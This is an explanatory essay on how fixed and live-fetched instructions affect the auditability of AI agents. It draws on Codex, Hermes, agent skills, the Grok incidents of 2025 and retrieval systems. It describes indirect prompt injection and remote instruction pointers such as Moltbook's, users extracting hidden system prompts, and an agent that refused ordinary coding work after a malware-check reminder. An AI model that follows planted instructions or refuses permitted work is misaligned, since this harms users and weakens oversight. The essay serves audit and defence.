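# Fixed versus live-fetched instructions and the auditability of AI agents

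## What shapes an agent's behavior and what it means to audit it

An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, calls a tool such as a search engine or a booking system, reads the result, and chooses again. Companies use agents to write software and deal with customers. Developers steer an agent mostly with ordinary-language text that the model reads before every step. Some of this text is the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top. The rest may include documents, notes from earlier sessions, and descriptions of the tools. The model's context is all the text it reads before producing its next output. Any part of the context that steers the agent is behavior-shaping text, whether or not somebody wrote it as an instruction.

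Fixed instructions are text that developers settle before they deploy the agent and change only with a new release. Live-fetched instructions are text that the agent loads while it runs, from a source that somebody can edit without a new release. Most working agents use both. A reviewer can read fixed instructions once and know that the agent will run on them until the next release. Live-fetched instructions let the agent follow a policy that changed this morning, but a reviewer who read everything last week has not read that policy.

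### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness, which is the code around the model, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool definitions and the user's request. Each tool definition gives the tool's name, a description of what it does and the form of input it accepts. Given this prompt, the model either answers the user or requests a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the request and the result to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model answers the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

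Suppose a clinic runs an appointment assistant. It has a system prompt and six tools, which find free slots, book visits, move them, cancel them, look up patient records and send text messages. It searches a folder of policy documents when a question comes up, and it saves patients' preferences in a memory. A patient writes to ask whether they can move Tuesday's visit. On the first pass, the context holds the system prompt, the six tool definitions, a note that this patient prefers mornings, and the message. The model requests the patient's record. On the next pass, with the record added to the context, the model searches the policy folder for the rule on late changes. By the time the agent moves the visit, it has read text from the clinic's developers, its office staff, the patient, the records system and its own earlier notes. Researchers test similarly built agents. *Cortex* (2026) describes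 τ²-Bench, a customer service benchmark in which the agent receives an airline, retail or telecom policy, tool definitions and a growing conversation with a simulated user.

The next action can be written as a draw from a probability distribution:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid S, R, M, T, H)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, which assigns a probability to each possible next action. $S$ is the system prompt, $R$ is retrieved text, $M$ is memory, $T$ is the set of tool definitions and $H$ is the history of messages and tool results. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, uses a shorter version in which the action depends on a static instruction, the current observation and the memory the agent retrieves for it. The survey distinguishes the whole memory store from the part retrieved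 at a given step, and $M$ stands for the retrieved part. The clinic may hold notes on nine thousand patients, but only the notes in the context can affect this call.

Because the action is sampled, the same text can lead to different actions on different runs, so even a reviewer who has read all of it knows only which actions are likely. The letters also mark where text came from, which may differ from where it appears in the context. For example, in many harnesses a policy paragraph arrives as a tool result and then stays in the history for every later step.

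The model retains nothing between calls, so, as *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg, 2026) explains, the context has to hold whatever the model needs to know about earlier steps. An exact copy of a call's context therefore gives an auditor everything the model had to go on apart from its weights, including any text that steered its action. In practice, the auditor may not be able to read all of it. When a Codex conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items. One of these is an encrypted block that stands in for the earlier conversation, and an auditor can save this block but cannot read it.

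Peleg Pelc and colleagues propose a notation for describing what a context contains at each step. They sort the pieces of a context by source: constant text, the state of the system, the state of the environment, earlier outputs of the model, and functions of any of these. Every piece except constant text carries a step number. A reviewer could use such a description to tell which parts of a context they can read in advance. The notation deliberately leaves out the wording, so they would still need the text itself.

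### When each text arrives

Text can enter the context at build time, at the start of a session or in the middle of a task. OpenDev, an open-source coding agent, uses all three. In the first phase, which Bui (2026) calls scaffolding in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, the program compiles the system prompt and the tool definitions before the user's first message. An earlier version built the prompt only after the first request. Bui dropped that approach because it delayed the first reply, and because tools that registered late stayed out of the prompt until someone refreshed it by hand. These were engineering reasons, but the change also means that a complete prompt can be inspected before the agent does anything. OpenDev still rebuilds the prompt when the set of tools changes, and it inserts reminders in long sessions because the opening instructions have less influence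 as a conversation grows.

Text can be fixed in advance even if an agent receives it late. If the wording of a reminder is in the released code, a reviewer can read it beforehand, even without knowing when the agent will see it. The same is true of many skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent opens when a task seems to call for them. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* documentation describes three stages of loading. At startup, the agent sees only each skill's name and description, about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. When a request matches the description, the agent reads the main instruction file, usually under 5,000 tokens. It opens further files only if it needs them, and when it runs a script, only the script's output enters the context. A reviewer can read the whole folder in advance, and Anthropic advises users to do so.

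That advice fails when a file in the folder refers to instructions stored elsewhere. Vercel's *web-design-guidelines* (2026) is a skill for checking the code of web pages, with about 840,500 installs. Its instruction file, only a few lines long, directs the agent to fetch the current guidelines from a public web address before each review and check the code against every rule there. A reviewer can read the whole file without seeing any of the rules, and the rules can change without any change to the file. Vercel says it designed the skill this way to keep the rules up to date.

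Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, describes a pointer that works the same way as Vercel's but has no stated limit, whereas Vercel's only brings in rules for one kind of task. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. Its installation instructions have the agent add an entry to a local task list, telling it to fetch a page from Moltbook's site every four hours or so and follow whatever the page contains. Willison points out that users have to hope the site's owner never turns on them or loses control of the site.

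Whether a pointer works also depends on where the skill runs. A skill on Anthropic's programming interface has no network access, so the agent cannot follow an outside link. The agent can follow that link in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where the same skill has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills (2026)* argues more generally that some of what a skill depends on may not exist yet when the agent finds the skill, or even when it activates it. In that case, nobody could have read everything beforehand.

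### A mixed case: the Hermes agent

Hermes, an open-source agent from the AI company Nous Research, has text at almost every point on this scale. Its *Prompt Assembly* documentation divides the system prompt into three layers. The stable layer holds the agent's identity, which users can replace with their own file, and guidance on tools. The context layer holds instructions from whoever calls the agent and files from the project it is working on. The volatile layer holds copies of the agent's memory and the user's profile, the time, and details of the machine. The documentation puts the index of available skills in the volatile layer in one list and in the stable layer in another.

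Even the "volatile" text stays the same from step to step, because the harness builds all three layers together and reuses the result. If the agent writes a new memory during a session, the file on disk changes at once, but the prompt keeps the old copy until the harness rebuilds it, for instance at the start of a new session or when it compresses a long conversation. An auditor who opens the memory file after an incident may therefore be reading text that the model never had in its prompt.

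Much of this design is meant to avoid repeated computation. Bolin explains that model providers can reuse earlier computation only when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an old one. Changing text near the top of the prompt during a long conversation therefore forces the provider to reprocess everything after it on the next call. When something changes, Codex and Hermes both tend to add a message at the end and leave the earlier text alone. This also helps auditors, because the history then shows the changes in the order they happened.

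Someone who saved only Hermes's stored system prompt would miss some of the text that reaches the model. Hermes can add temporary instructions, material from plugins and passages from an outside memory service when it calls the model. It also loads instruction files from subfolders as it works in them.

The developers of Hermes do review part of the prompt before release. A one-line change in the code can alter the prompt without the new wording showing up in the list of changes, so they generate the actual text that a standard installation sends before the user's first message, including the tool definitions. They save this text alongside the code for nine configurations. An automatic test fails if the saved text is out of date, and the core team must approve any change to it. The saved text leaves out whatever users add, such as their own identity file, project files and extra skills, so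 whoever runs a customized copy has to review those additions.

### What an audit has to establish

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it means that someone can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces, keeps and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing means reconstructing the system's behavior from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. In their view, no agent system can be accountable without being auditable.

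They break auditability into five dimensions, each tied to a question an auditor has to answer. Suppose the clinic's agent cancels a follow-up visit and the patient complains a week later.

- Action recoverability: what happened? The record has to show the cancellation in enough detail to reconstruct it. A log entry that the agent used the cancel tool, with no appointment number, is too thin.
- Lifecycle coverage: in what context did it happen? Perhaps the agent first tried to move the visit, met a refusal and only then cancelled. Retries, approvals and handovers between agents all belong in the record.
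- Policy checkability: can an auditor tell from the record whether the agent complied? Nian and colleagues allow three results: the agent complied, it violated the policy, or the record cannot settle the matter. If the clinic requires a patient's confirmation before any cancellation and the log has no field for confirmations, no cancellation can be checked against that rule, however many events the log holds.
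- Responsibility attribution: who or what was responsible? The chain may run from a user through the agent, a skill and a tool to an outside service, sometimes with a human approval along the way.
- Evidence integrity: can the auditor trust the record? At the weakest level anyone with access can alter an entry unnoticed. At the strongest, digital signatures let an outsider verify the record.

Each of the first four can fail while the others hold, and without integrity none of them is much use. A system is auditable only relative to a set of policies and to thresholds that its operator chooses, and Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set them. They also consider only rules that a machine can check, such as "get confirmation before cancelling", which excludes rules like "do not reveal anything that could identify a patient". They have tested parts of the scheme separately but have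 not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system.

This scheme has no separate dimension for behavior-shaping text, but such text matters most for attribution. Suppose the log shows the cancellation, the missing confirmation and the tool call, but not the policy paragraph the agent retrieved. The auditor can establish that the agent broke the rule, but not whether a staff member had put a mistake into the policy or the model failed to follow a correct one, and the clinic would need a different fix in each case.

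### Prior review and reconstruction

People use the word "audit" for two activities. Prior review is inspecting the text that shapes an agent's behavior before the agent acts on it. Reconstruction is establishing, after an action, what the agent had read and why it acted. Before deployment, a reviewer has the code and configuration but no behavior to examine. Afterwards, an auditor has whatever records survive, and Nian and colleagues point out that later analysis cannot recover a detail that nobody recorded and that left no trace.

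*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well automated auditors do with each kind of evidence. Before a run, the auditors saw only an agent's declared configuration and had to flag capabilities that its task did not need. Across 1,187 configurations, flagging every capability scored an F1 of 0.601 (F1 accounts for both false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). The best method, a language model acting as judge, scored 0.695. After a run, the auditors saw the complete record and had to name the step that caused the failure. The best auditor's first choice was correct in 45% of 126 failed runs, compared with 12% for random guessing.

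These two results measure different tasks, so they cannot show which kind of audit is easier. The first also rests on uneven labels. In one of its six data sources, the needed capability always came first in the list, so a rule that looked only at position got every answer right. Zhao and colleagues tested programs and models, not human reviewers. Even so, the scores are a reason not to treat access as the whole problem, since these auditors had the evidence and still missed a great deal.

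A design can serve one kind of audit well and the other badly. Suppose the clinic pastes every policy into the system prompt and keeps no logs. A reviewer can read all the standing instructions before launch and use the release number to tell which version was in force on any later date. But when the patient complains, nobody can recover what the patient wrote or what the records system returned. Now suppose the clinic loads its policies live and saves the full context of every call in a signed log. A reviewer in January can't read the policy the agent will load in March, but an auditor in April can see exactly which paragraph the agent received. If the clinic still has the same model, the auditor can also run that call many times with and without the paragraph to see whether removing it stops the cancellations.

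### The clinic's texts on the day before launch

The clinic built five of the agent's tools itself. The sixth, which sends text messages, comes from an outside company through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents discover and call tools on separate servers. A reviewer checking the agent the day before launch would find the following.

| Text | What the reviewer can read | Who or what can change it later |
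|---|---|---|
| System prompt ($S$) | All of it | The developers, with a new release |
| Definitions of the five in-house tools ($T$) | All of them | The developers, with a new release |
| Definition of the messaging tool ($T$) | The current version | The outside company, at any time |
| Policy folder ($R$) | The current files, but not which passages the agent will retrieve for a given patient | Office staff, at any time |
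| Memory ($M$) | An empty store, and any instructions on what to write there | The agent, after any conversation |
| History ($H$) | Test conversations only | Patients, and every tool that returns a result |

Only the first two rows are fixed instructions. The clinic could also fix the policy folder by freezing the files into each release, but then a change in opening hours would have to wait for the next release. It could keep its own copy of the messaging tool's definition, but the copy might stop matching what the outside company's server does. It could switch off the memory and have the agent ask patients for their preferences each time. It can't fix or remove the history, because an appointment assistant has to read what patients write. Even an agent with entirely fixed instructions acts partly on text that nobody could have reviewed in advance.

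## Agents whose instructions are fixed before deployment

If the clinic copied its policies into the system prompt, wrote its own definition of the messaging tool and switched off the memory, none of the standing text would change between releases. Retrieved text $R$ and memory $M$ would drop out of the formula for the next action:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid S_v, T_v, H_t)$$

The subscript $v$ is the release number. Every patient who writes to release 14 gets an agent with the same system prompt $S_{14}$ and tool definitions $T_{14}$. The history $H_t$ still varies, and the model $\pi_\theta$ usually runs on another company's computers.

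### How developers fix the text

The simplest method is to keep the prompt in version control, which records every version of a file, who changed it and when. The French AI company Mistral does this with its open-source coding agent Vibe. Willison notes in *54 posts tagged "system-prompts"* that Vibe's most important prompts are in separate text files, so a reviewer can find them without searching the code.

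Developers can also compile the prompt into the program. *Prompt Engineering*, a chapter comparing the code of two coding agents, describes how Codex does this with a base prompt of about 276 lines. Changing the compiled text takes a new build, but OpenAI's *config sample* for Codex includes a setting that replaces the built-in instructions with any file the user chooses. The chapter's conclusion that compiling the prompt leaves "no chance of tampering" is therefore too strong.

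A fixed design also needs a closed list of tools, which can give a reviewer more certainty than the prompt does. If the clinic's agent has no tool for issuing refunds, it can't issue one, whatever a patient writes, whereas an instruction never to issue refunds only makes a refund unlikely. General-purpose tools weaken this guarantee. Codex has a tool that runs commands on the user's computer, so OpenAI runs that tool in a sandbox that restricts access to files and the network. Bolin explains that the sandbox covers only that tool, and that tools users add from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

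Finally, developers can issue each release with a manifest that lists its files and a hash of each one. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Changing one comma in the prompt produces a different hash, so an auditor who has a file and the manifest can confirm that the file belonged to release 14. The clinic can hash its prompt, tool definitions, harness and settings, but not the weights of a model it rents. For the model, it can record only the name and version that the provider reports.

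### What a reviewer can do with fixed text

A reviewer can read all the standing instructions and check them for contradictory rules and missing required policies. Testers can use the same prompt and tools that the agent will use with patients. If the log of a disputed cancellation records the release number, an auditor can open that release's prompt and see whether it told the agent to get confirmation first.

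Reviewers can also compare versions instead of rereading everything. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) compares two prompts that Anthropic published for its chat product. Willison had Anthropic's coding agent split the published page into one file per model and give each version its publication date, so that ordinary programming tools could mark the differences. The newer prompt had a much longer section on child safety, a new section on eating disorders, and an instruction to attempt a task with minor details missing instead of asking about them first.

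Some lines had disappeared from the prompt, including one telling Claude to avoid the words "genuinely" and "honestly". Willison presumes that Anthropic removed it because the new model no longer overused them. If so, the deletion didn't reflect a change in what Anthropic wanted. When the prompt and the model change together, comparing the prompts can't show how the agent's behavior has changed, so testers have to run the new model with the new prompt.

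### How Codex's compiled prompt became replaceable

Codex's developers began moving away from a fixed prompt in December 2025. *Commit graph*, a mirror of part of the Codex change history, shows that on December 4 they added a way for the program to request information about models from a server. Four days later they added a change described as "Making sure we can override base instructions". On the same day, according to *Agent IDE*, another copy of the repository, they introduced digital signatures for the Linux version of the program. A signature lets users check that the program came from OpenAI unaltered, but it doesn't cover text that the program downloads later.

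In the January 2026 code, *clean models manager (#9168)*, Codex looked for the chosen model's record in a list from the server and used the built-in record only if it didn't find one. It saved the downloaded list on the user's computer for a limited time and downloaded it again if the server signaled a new version, even during a session. The download happened only if a feature switch was on, and never for users who logged in with an API key. Ten days later, Bolin described the instructions as bundled into the program, which was still true of the built-in copy.

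By April, OpenAI was directing users to the saved list. Its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and how it added a line to Codex's instructions to stop them. For users who liked the goblins, it gives a command that copies the GPT-5.5 instructions out of the saved list, deletes the lines about goblins, and starts Codex with the edited copy. Someone who had read only the prompt compiled into the program could therefore have missed the instructions Codex was using.

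A company can keep Codex on instructions it has reviewed by saving them to a file and having Codex load it, because a file the user names takes precedence over the downloaded record. The company would then have to watch for OpenAI's later corrections and decide whether to adopt them.

The model can change in a similar way. In the January code, if the user hadn't named a model, Codex chose codex-auto-balanced when the user had logged in through ChatGPT and the list of available models included it. Otherwise it chose a default written into the program. Two people with the same program and settings could therefore get different models, and with them different base instructions. Naming the model in the settings prevents this particular substitution.

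### Text that the stored prompt leaves out

Even when nobody replaces a prompt, the stored version may be a template, as with the Grok prompts that xAI published in May 2025. In Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a Chinese repost of them, a line about searching the web appears only if search is on, and a passage about memory appears only if memory is on. Two such switches produce four possible prompts. Reviewers can read all four, but they need to know which one a given user received.

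Claude Code has far more variations. Piebald AI's *Claude Code system prompts*, a collection updated with each release, lists more than 500 pieces of prompt text in the program. Claude Code adds many of them only under certain conditions. *Prompt Engineering* also reports that Claude Code's instructions differ for Anthropic employees and outside users. It says the prompt for outside users asks for extra concision, while the one for employees favors more explanation and requires a separate agent to verify risky edits. If so, employees' everyday use of Claude Code does not test the instructions customers get.

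Outsiders can at least extract this text, because Claude Code runs on the user's computer. Text that a provider adds on its own servers is harder to examine. Bolin explains that OpenAI's server, not the developer's program, assembles the final prompt. Each message's role determines how much weight it should carry, with "system" at the top, followed by "developer", "user" and "assistant". OpenAI's server controls the system message, so the highest-priority text comes from neither the developer nor the user.

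Willison found signs of such text in August 2025 by asking GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's programming interface. The model gave the right date, though the request didn't contain it. When Willison added an instruction to speak French, the model gave the date in French, so the developer's instruction had not displaced the hidden text. Another user, Tommy Hughes, got the model to output what seemed to be the full hidden prompt, which set the default level of detail to 3 on a ten-point scale. Willison thought the leaked text was probably accurate but couldn't confirm it. If OpenAI changed a default like this, the clinic's agent might start writing longer or shorter messages to patients without a new release. xAI also adds text to developers' requests but has published it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

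A provider's addition can also stop an agent from working. In *Regression*, a Hacker News discussion, a user describes writing code with Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service. Each time the agent read a file, the service added an instruction to check it for malware. The agent spent time and money on the check, found nothing wrong, and then took the same instruction to mean that it must not write or change any code. The discussion links to a GitHub issue whose title describes the reminder on every read as a regression (a fault that has come back) that still makes subagents (helper agents) refuse work. These users' accounts don't establish how often agents refused. But a customer who had reviewed every word of their own prompt would not have found the instruction there, and would need a log of the text the model received.

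### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok is xAI's chatbot, which users of the social network X can summon by tagging it in a post. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's explanation that someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. According to xAI, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to add checks so that employees couldn't alter the prompt without review, to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and to publish its system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.

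Two months later, the published prompt helped outsiders identify a likely cause of Grok's offensive posts. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that over the July 4 weekend xAI added a line to the public prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On July 8 Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line the same day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Willison's best guess was that the posts resulted from this line combined with another telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased.

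xAI then blamed different text. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the company apologized late that Friday and attributed the replies to "deprecated code". The full statement, which the Dutch page *groks instructies* reproduces, describes a change at about 11 p.m. on July 7 to code that ran before the bot. This code added a set of old instructions to the prompt. It stayed active for 16 hours, and xAI switched the bot off on the afternoon of July 8.

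To find the cause, xAI's staff removed parts of the added text, tested the results, and identified three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok reinforce what users had already written in a thread, including hate speech. The instructions were the same for everyone during those hours, but what Grok imitated depended on the live posts. A reviewer who read the instructions in advance could have recognized the danger but could not have predicted the replies.

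Willison checked the published prompts and found that the line about offending people had never appeared in them. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison recommended that it publish new prompts automatically whenever it deployed them. Even automatic publishing might have missed the added text, because it came from other code. To catch it, xAI would have had to publish the final prompt, including everything its programs had added.

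Publication let outsiders see when xAI added and removed the line about politically incorrect claims, but they still couldn't check xAI's account of the cause. They had no public copy of the full prompt from those 16 hours, so they couldn't repeat the company's experiments. They also couldn't rule out that the published line had contributed, since both changes came within a few days of the incident.

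The following week, xAI described two more problems, this time with its new model, Grok 4. When users asked for Grok's surname, the model searched the internet and found a viral meme about it calling itself MechaHitler. When users asked what it thought, it searched for the opinions of Musk or xAI. An outsider could not have found either answer by reading the whole prompt, because the model was getting them from live search results. xAI responded by adding more fixed instructions for Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity and to form its own view. The company published these changes, which Willison (2025) collected, so outsiders could see exactly what it had added.

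### What Anthropic publishes

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight AI companies and found that only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their frontier products. Anthropic has published prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024 and keeps a dated record of changes.

This record is also incomplete. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* documentation, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions for other chats, including all those with web search turned on. Updates to these prompts also don't apply to developers who use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface. If the clinic built its agent that way, reviewing the published prompt would reveal nothing about the agent's instructions.

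Willison points out that Anthropic also leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools, which specify what the model can do and when. He asked Claude for an exact copy and received a list of 23 tools. Claude's copy is weaker evidence than a file from Anthropic, because a model can misquote its context. A model may also output a prompt that isn't its own. When one user got Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok, to output what looked like its system prompt, Willison thought the model might have searched the web and found the regular version's prompt.

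Anthropic's record is still useful for learning what the company asks of its model and how those requests have changed. It is less useful for investigating a particular conversation, because the reader can't tell whether that conversation used the published version.

### Why the same text can lead to different behavior

Suppose the clinic solves all these problems and knows exactly what text its model receives. Because the model samples its actions, the clinic still has to find out how often they go wrong. Say that a patient asks a question about cancelling but hasn't confirmed, and that the agent wrongly cancels with probability $p$. If the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ tests is

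$$(1-p)^n$$

An agent that fails 1% of the time would still pass 100 tests in a row about 37% of the time. The clinic would need 299 passes in a row to rule out a failure rate of 1% or higher with 95% confidence. At 400 such conversations a month, a 1% failure rate would produce about four wrong cancellations. This calculation covers only one scenario, and real patients will phrase their questions in ways the clinic never tested.

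Developers can reduce the variation by having the model always choose the most probable next token, but a hosted model may still not give identical results. The server processes requests from many customers together, and the number of requests can affect the order in which its chips add up numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can produce a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference may change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the response can then diverge. So if an auditor reruns a disputed conversation once and gets a different action, the log may still be correct.

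Some behavior also comes from training and has no source in the prompt. OpenAI traced its models' mentions of goblins to a "Nerdy" personality that users could choose in ChatGPT. The personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". Its prompt included an instruction to use playful language, but OpenAI found that a reward it had used in training to encourage the personality also favored answers with creatures in them. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI then released GPT-5.5 without the personality, and mentions of goblins increased again. An auditor could have read that model's entire prompt without finding an instruction to mention them.

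The Grok incident in July raised a similar question about blame. xAI maintained that the fault was independent of the underlying model. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that a small change to the prompt wouldn't push other companies' models into racism. Both could be right in part. xAI's experiments are evidence that the added lines helped cause the replies, but as Bicking argues, the same lines might have done little harm with a different model. Testing the text on several models would help to separate the prompt's effect from the model's, which can't be done by reading the text alone.

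The model also has to reconcile instructions from different places. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* describes conflicts the company found in its own employees' use of Claude Code. The system prompt, the skills and the user's request disagreed, so a single request might contain one instruction to leave documentation as appropriate and another not to add comments. Anthropic reports that Claude can generally work out what the user wants, but a reviewer who has read only the system prompt doesn't know which other instructions will conflict with it, or which instruction the model will follow.

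### Chrome's ban on remotely hosted code

Google requires the code in Chrome extensions to be fixed before review. Extensions are small programs that people add to the browser, and Google reviews them before listing them in its store. Under Manifest V3, the current rules for extensions, the package a developer submits must contain all the code the extension will run, so an extension may not download a script from a server and run it. Google says this makes its reviews more reliable and efficient. If extensions could load outside code, a developer could submit a harmless one and replace its script after approval.

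Google still allows extensions to download data, such as exchange rates or a setting that turns on a feature whose code is already in the package. The distinction between data and code is hard to apply to an agent, because any text in its context can steer it. Google's policy also prohibits an extension from including an interpreter that runs complex commands downloaded as data, and a model that reads a policy page and acts on it is close to such an interpreter. If the clinic applied the ban strictly, its agent couldn't read patients' messages.

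A reviewer also learns less from reading an agent's complete instructions than from reading an extension's complete code. If an extension's code sends the user's browsing history to a server, a skilled reviewer can usually find the instruction and work out when it will run. A reviewer who finds the rule "confirm before cancelling" in the clinic's prompt knows what the developers wanted but not how often the model will comply.

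Chrome's permissions are a better model for the clinic. An extension has to declare which browser features it needs, and Chrome blocks access to the rest. The clinic's closed list of tools works much the same way. The clinic could also program the cancellation tool to reject any request without a recorded confirmation from the patient. Reviewers could check that rule in ordinary code, and it would apply however the model interpreted its instructions.

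## Documents and skills retrieved during a task

A clinic with a few pages of rules can copy them all into the system prompt. A clinic might instead have 1,000 short policy documents, on subjects such as interpreters and late changes, with office staff editing some of them every week. Sending them all to the model on every call would be slow and expensive, so the agent searches the folder and reads only what the search returns. The policy text it reads can therefore differ from one patient to the next, even if the prompt, tools and model have not changed since release 14.

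### How a search adds text to the context

Developers call this retrieval. A typical system prepares the documents in advance and searches them whenever the agent asks.

1. A program splits long documents into passages, often of a few hundred words. The clinic's documents are short enough to stay whole.
2. An embedding model, a smaller model for comparing texts, converts each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The program stores the vectors and the passages together in an index.
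3. When the agent sends a query, the same embedding model converts the query into a vector, and the program scores the passages by how closely their vectors match it.
4. The harness puts the highest-scoring passages, perhaps five of them, into the context, and the model reads them before it chooses its next action.

A common score is the cosine similarity:

$$\operatorname{sim}(q, d_i) = \frac{q \cdot d_i}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d_i \rVert}$$

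Here $q$ is the query's vector and $d_i$ is the vector of passage $i$. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It measures how similar two texts are in meaning, not whether a passage applies to the case. An outdated rule on late changes and the rule that replaced it may get almost the same score because they are about the same thing.

An agent's model usually writes its own search queries. When a patient asks to move Tuesday's visit, the model may search for "late changes" on one run and "rescheduling after surgery" on another, and get different documents. So the text the agent reads can vary between runs, even before the model samples an action.

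### Why reading every document is not enough

A reviewer who spent a minute on each of the clinic's documents would finish the folder in about 17 hours. They would have read every sentence that the search can return, but not the combinations in which the agent will see them. The number of ways to choose 5 documents out of 1,000 is

$$\binom{1000}{5} = \frac{1000 \cdot 999 \cdot 998 \cdot 997 \cdot 996}{5 \cdot 4 \cdot 3 \cdot 2 \cdot 1} = 8{,}250{,}291{,}250{,}200$$

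or about 8.25 trillion. At one set per second, checking them all would take about 261,000 years.

Most of these sets will never come up, because documents on related subjects tend to score highly together. But which ones do depends on what patients ask and how the model words its queries, and the reviewer knows neither in advance.

The combination of retrieved documents matters because one document can qualify another. Suppose the clinic's general policy lets patients cancel by text message up to a day before a visit, but a separate document from the surgery department requires a nurse to phone the patient before anyone cancels a visit after an operation. Both rules are correct and passed review. If a patient writes "please cancel Thursday" and the search returns only the general policy, the agent may cancel a visit that a nurse should have discussed with the patient first. Splitting a long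 document into passages can cause the same fault if a rule ends up in one passage and its exception in the next.

The clinic can reduce this risk by repeating the exception in the general policy, or by moving it into the system prompt, where the agent always has it. Testers can also run several hundred real questions through the search and read the results. This checks only a sample of the contexts, so they could still miss a rare harmful combination.

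### What a change to the index does

With retrieval, the formula for the agent's next action becomes

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid S_v, R(q_t, I_d), T_v, H_t)$$

where $q_t$ is the query at step $t$, $I_d$ is the index on day $d$, and $R(q_t, I_d)$ is the text that the search returns. The release number $v$ doesn't identify the index, which can change every day.

Adding a document can change what the agent reads, just as editing one does. Suppose an agent reads the five highest-scoring documents for each query, and the surgery department's rule comes fifth for one query, with a score of 0.71. Staff then add a leaflet on text reminders that mentions cancelling, and it scores 0.74 for the same query. The surgery rule drops to sixth, so the agent no longer reads it after that query, even though nobody has edited the rule, the prompt or the model. A reviewer who checked the leaflet by itself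 would have found nothing wrong.

Developers can also reorder the results without changing any document, by switching to another embedding model or splitting the text differently. The index may lag behind the folder, too. If a program rebuilds the index each night and staff correct a mistake at nine in the morning, the agent keeps reading the mistake until the next rebuild. An auditor who opens the folder after an incident will find the corrected rule, so they need the saved context or a dated snapshot of the index to learn what the agent read.

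### Documents that act as instructions

The clinic's staff wrote most of these documents to inform people, but the model computes its next action from everything in its context, regardless of purpose. For example, a guide for receptionists might include an instruction to cancel a patient's remaining visits after two missed ones. An experienced receptionist would know to ask the doctor first, but an agent with a cancellation tool may follow the instruction without asking.

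Statements of fact also affect what the agent does. If a document says that a doctor sees no new patients on Fridays, the agent should stop offering those slots. The clinic therefore can't solve the problem by having the agent ignore what it retrieves. The agent needs judgment to use the facts and recognize which directions are meant for someone else.

Databases avoid a similar problem by keeping commands and data apart. A program can send a database a command with blanks in it and the values to fill them separately, so the database never treats a customer's name as part of the command. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, point out that skills lack this separation, because a skill's instructions and the data it works on reach the model as the same kind of text. The same is true of a retrieved policy. A harness can label a passage as reference material, and developers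 can train models to respect such labels, which makes a model less likely to follow a stray instruction but doesn't rule it out.

Outsiders can exploit this by planting instructions in text that an agent is likely to read, an attack security researchers call indirect prompt injection. In the general pattern described by the security company Snyk (2026), someone posts the text in a public place, a user's agent fetches it during an ordinary task, and the model treats it as a legitimate command. Neither the user nor the developer of the tool that fetched the text has done anything wrong.

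The risk depends on who can write to the sources the agent searches and on what the agent can do. Only staff can edit the clinic's policy folder. If the clinic added patients' uploaded letters to the same index, one patient's letter could affect how the agent dealt with another patient.

### How an agent opens a skill

Skills are designed to put instructions into the context. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December. Several dozen agent products have since adopted it, according to Li and colleagues. The agent starts with only each skill's name and description. It opens the main file when a request seems to match, and other files if it needs them.

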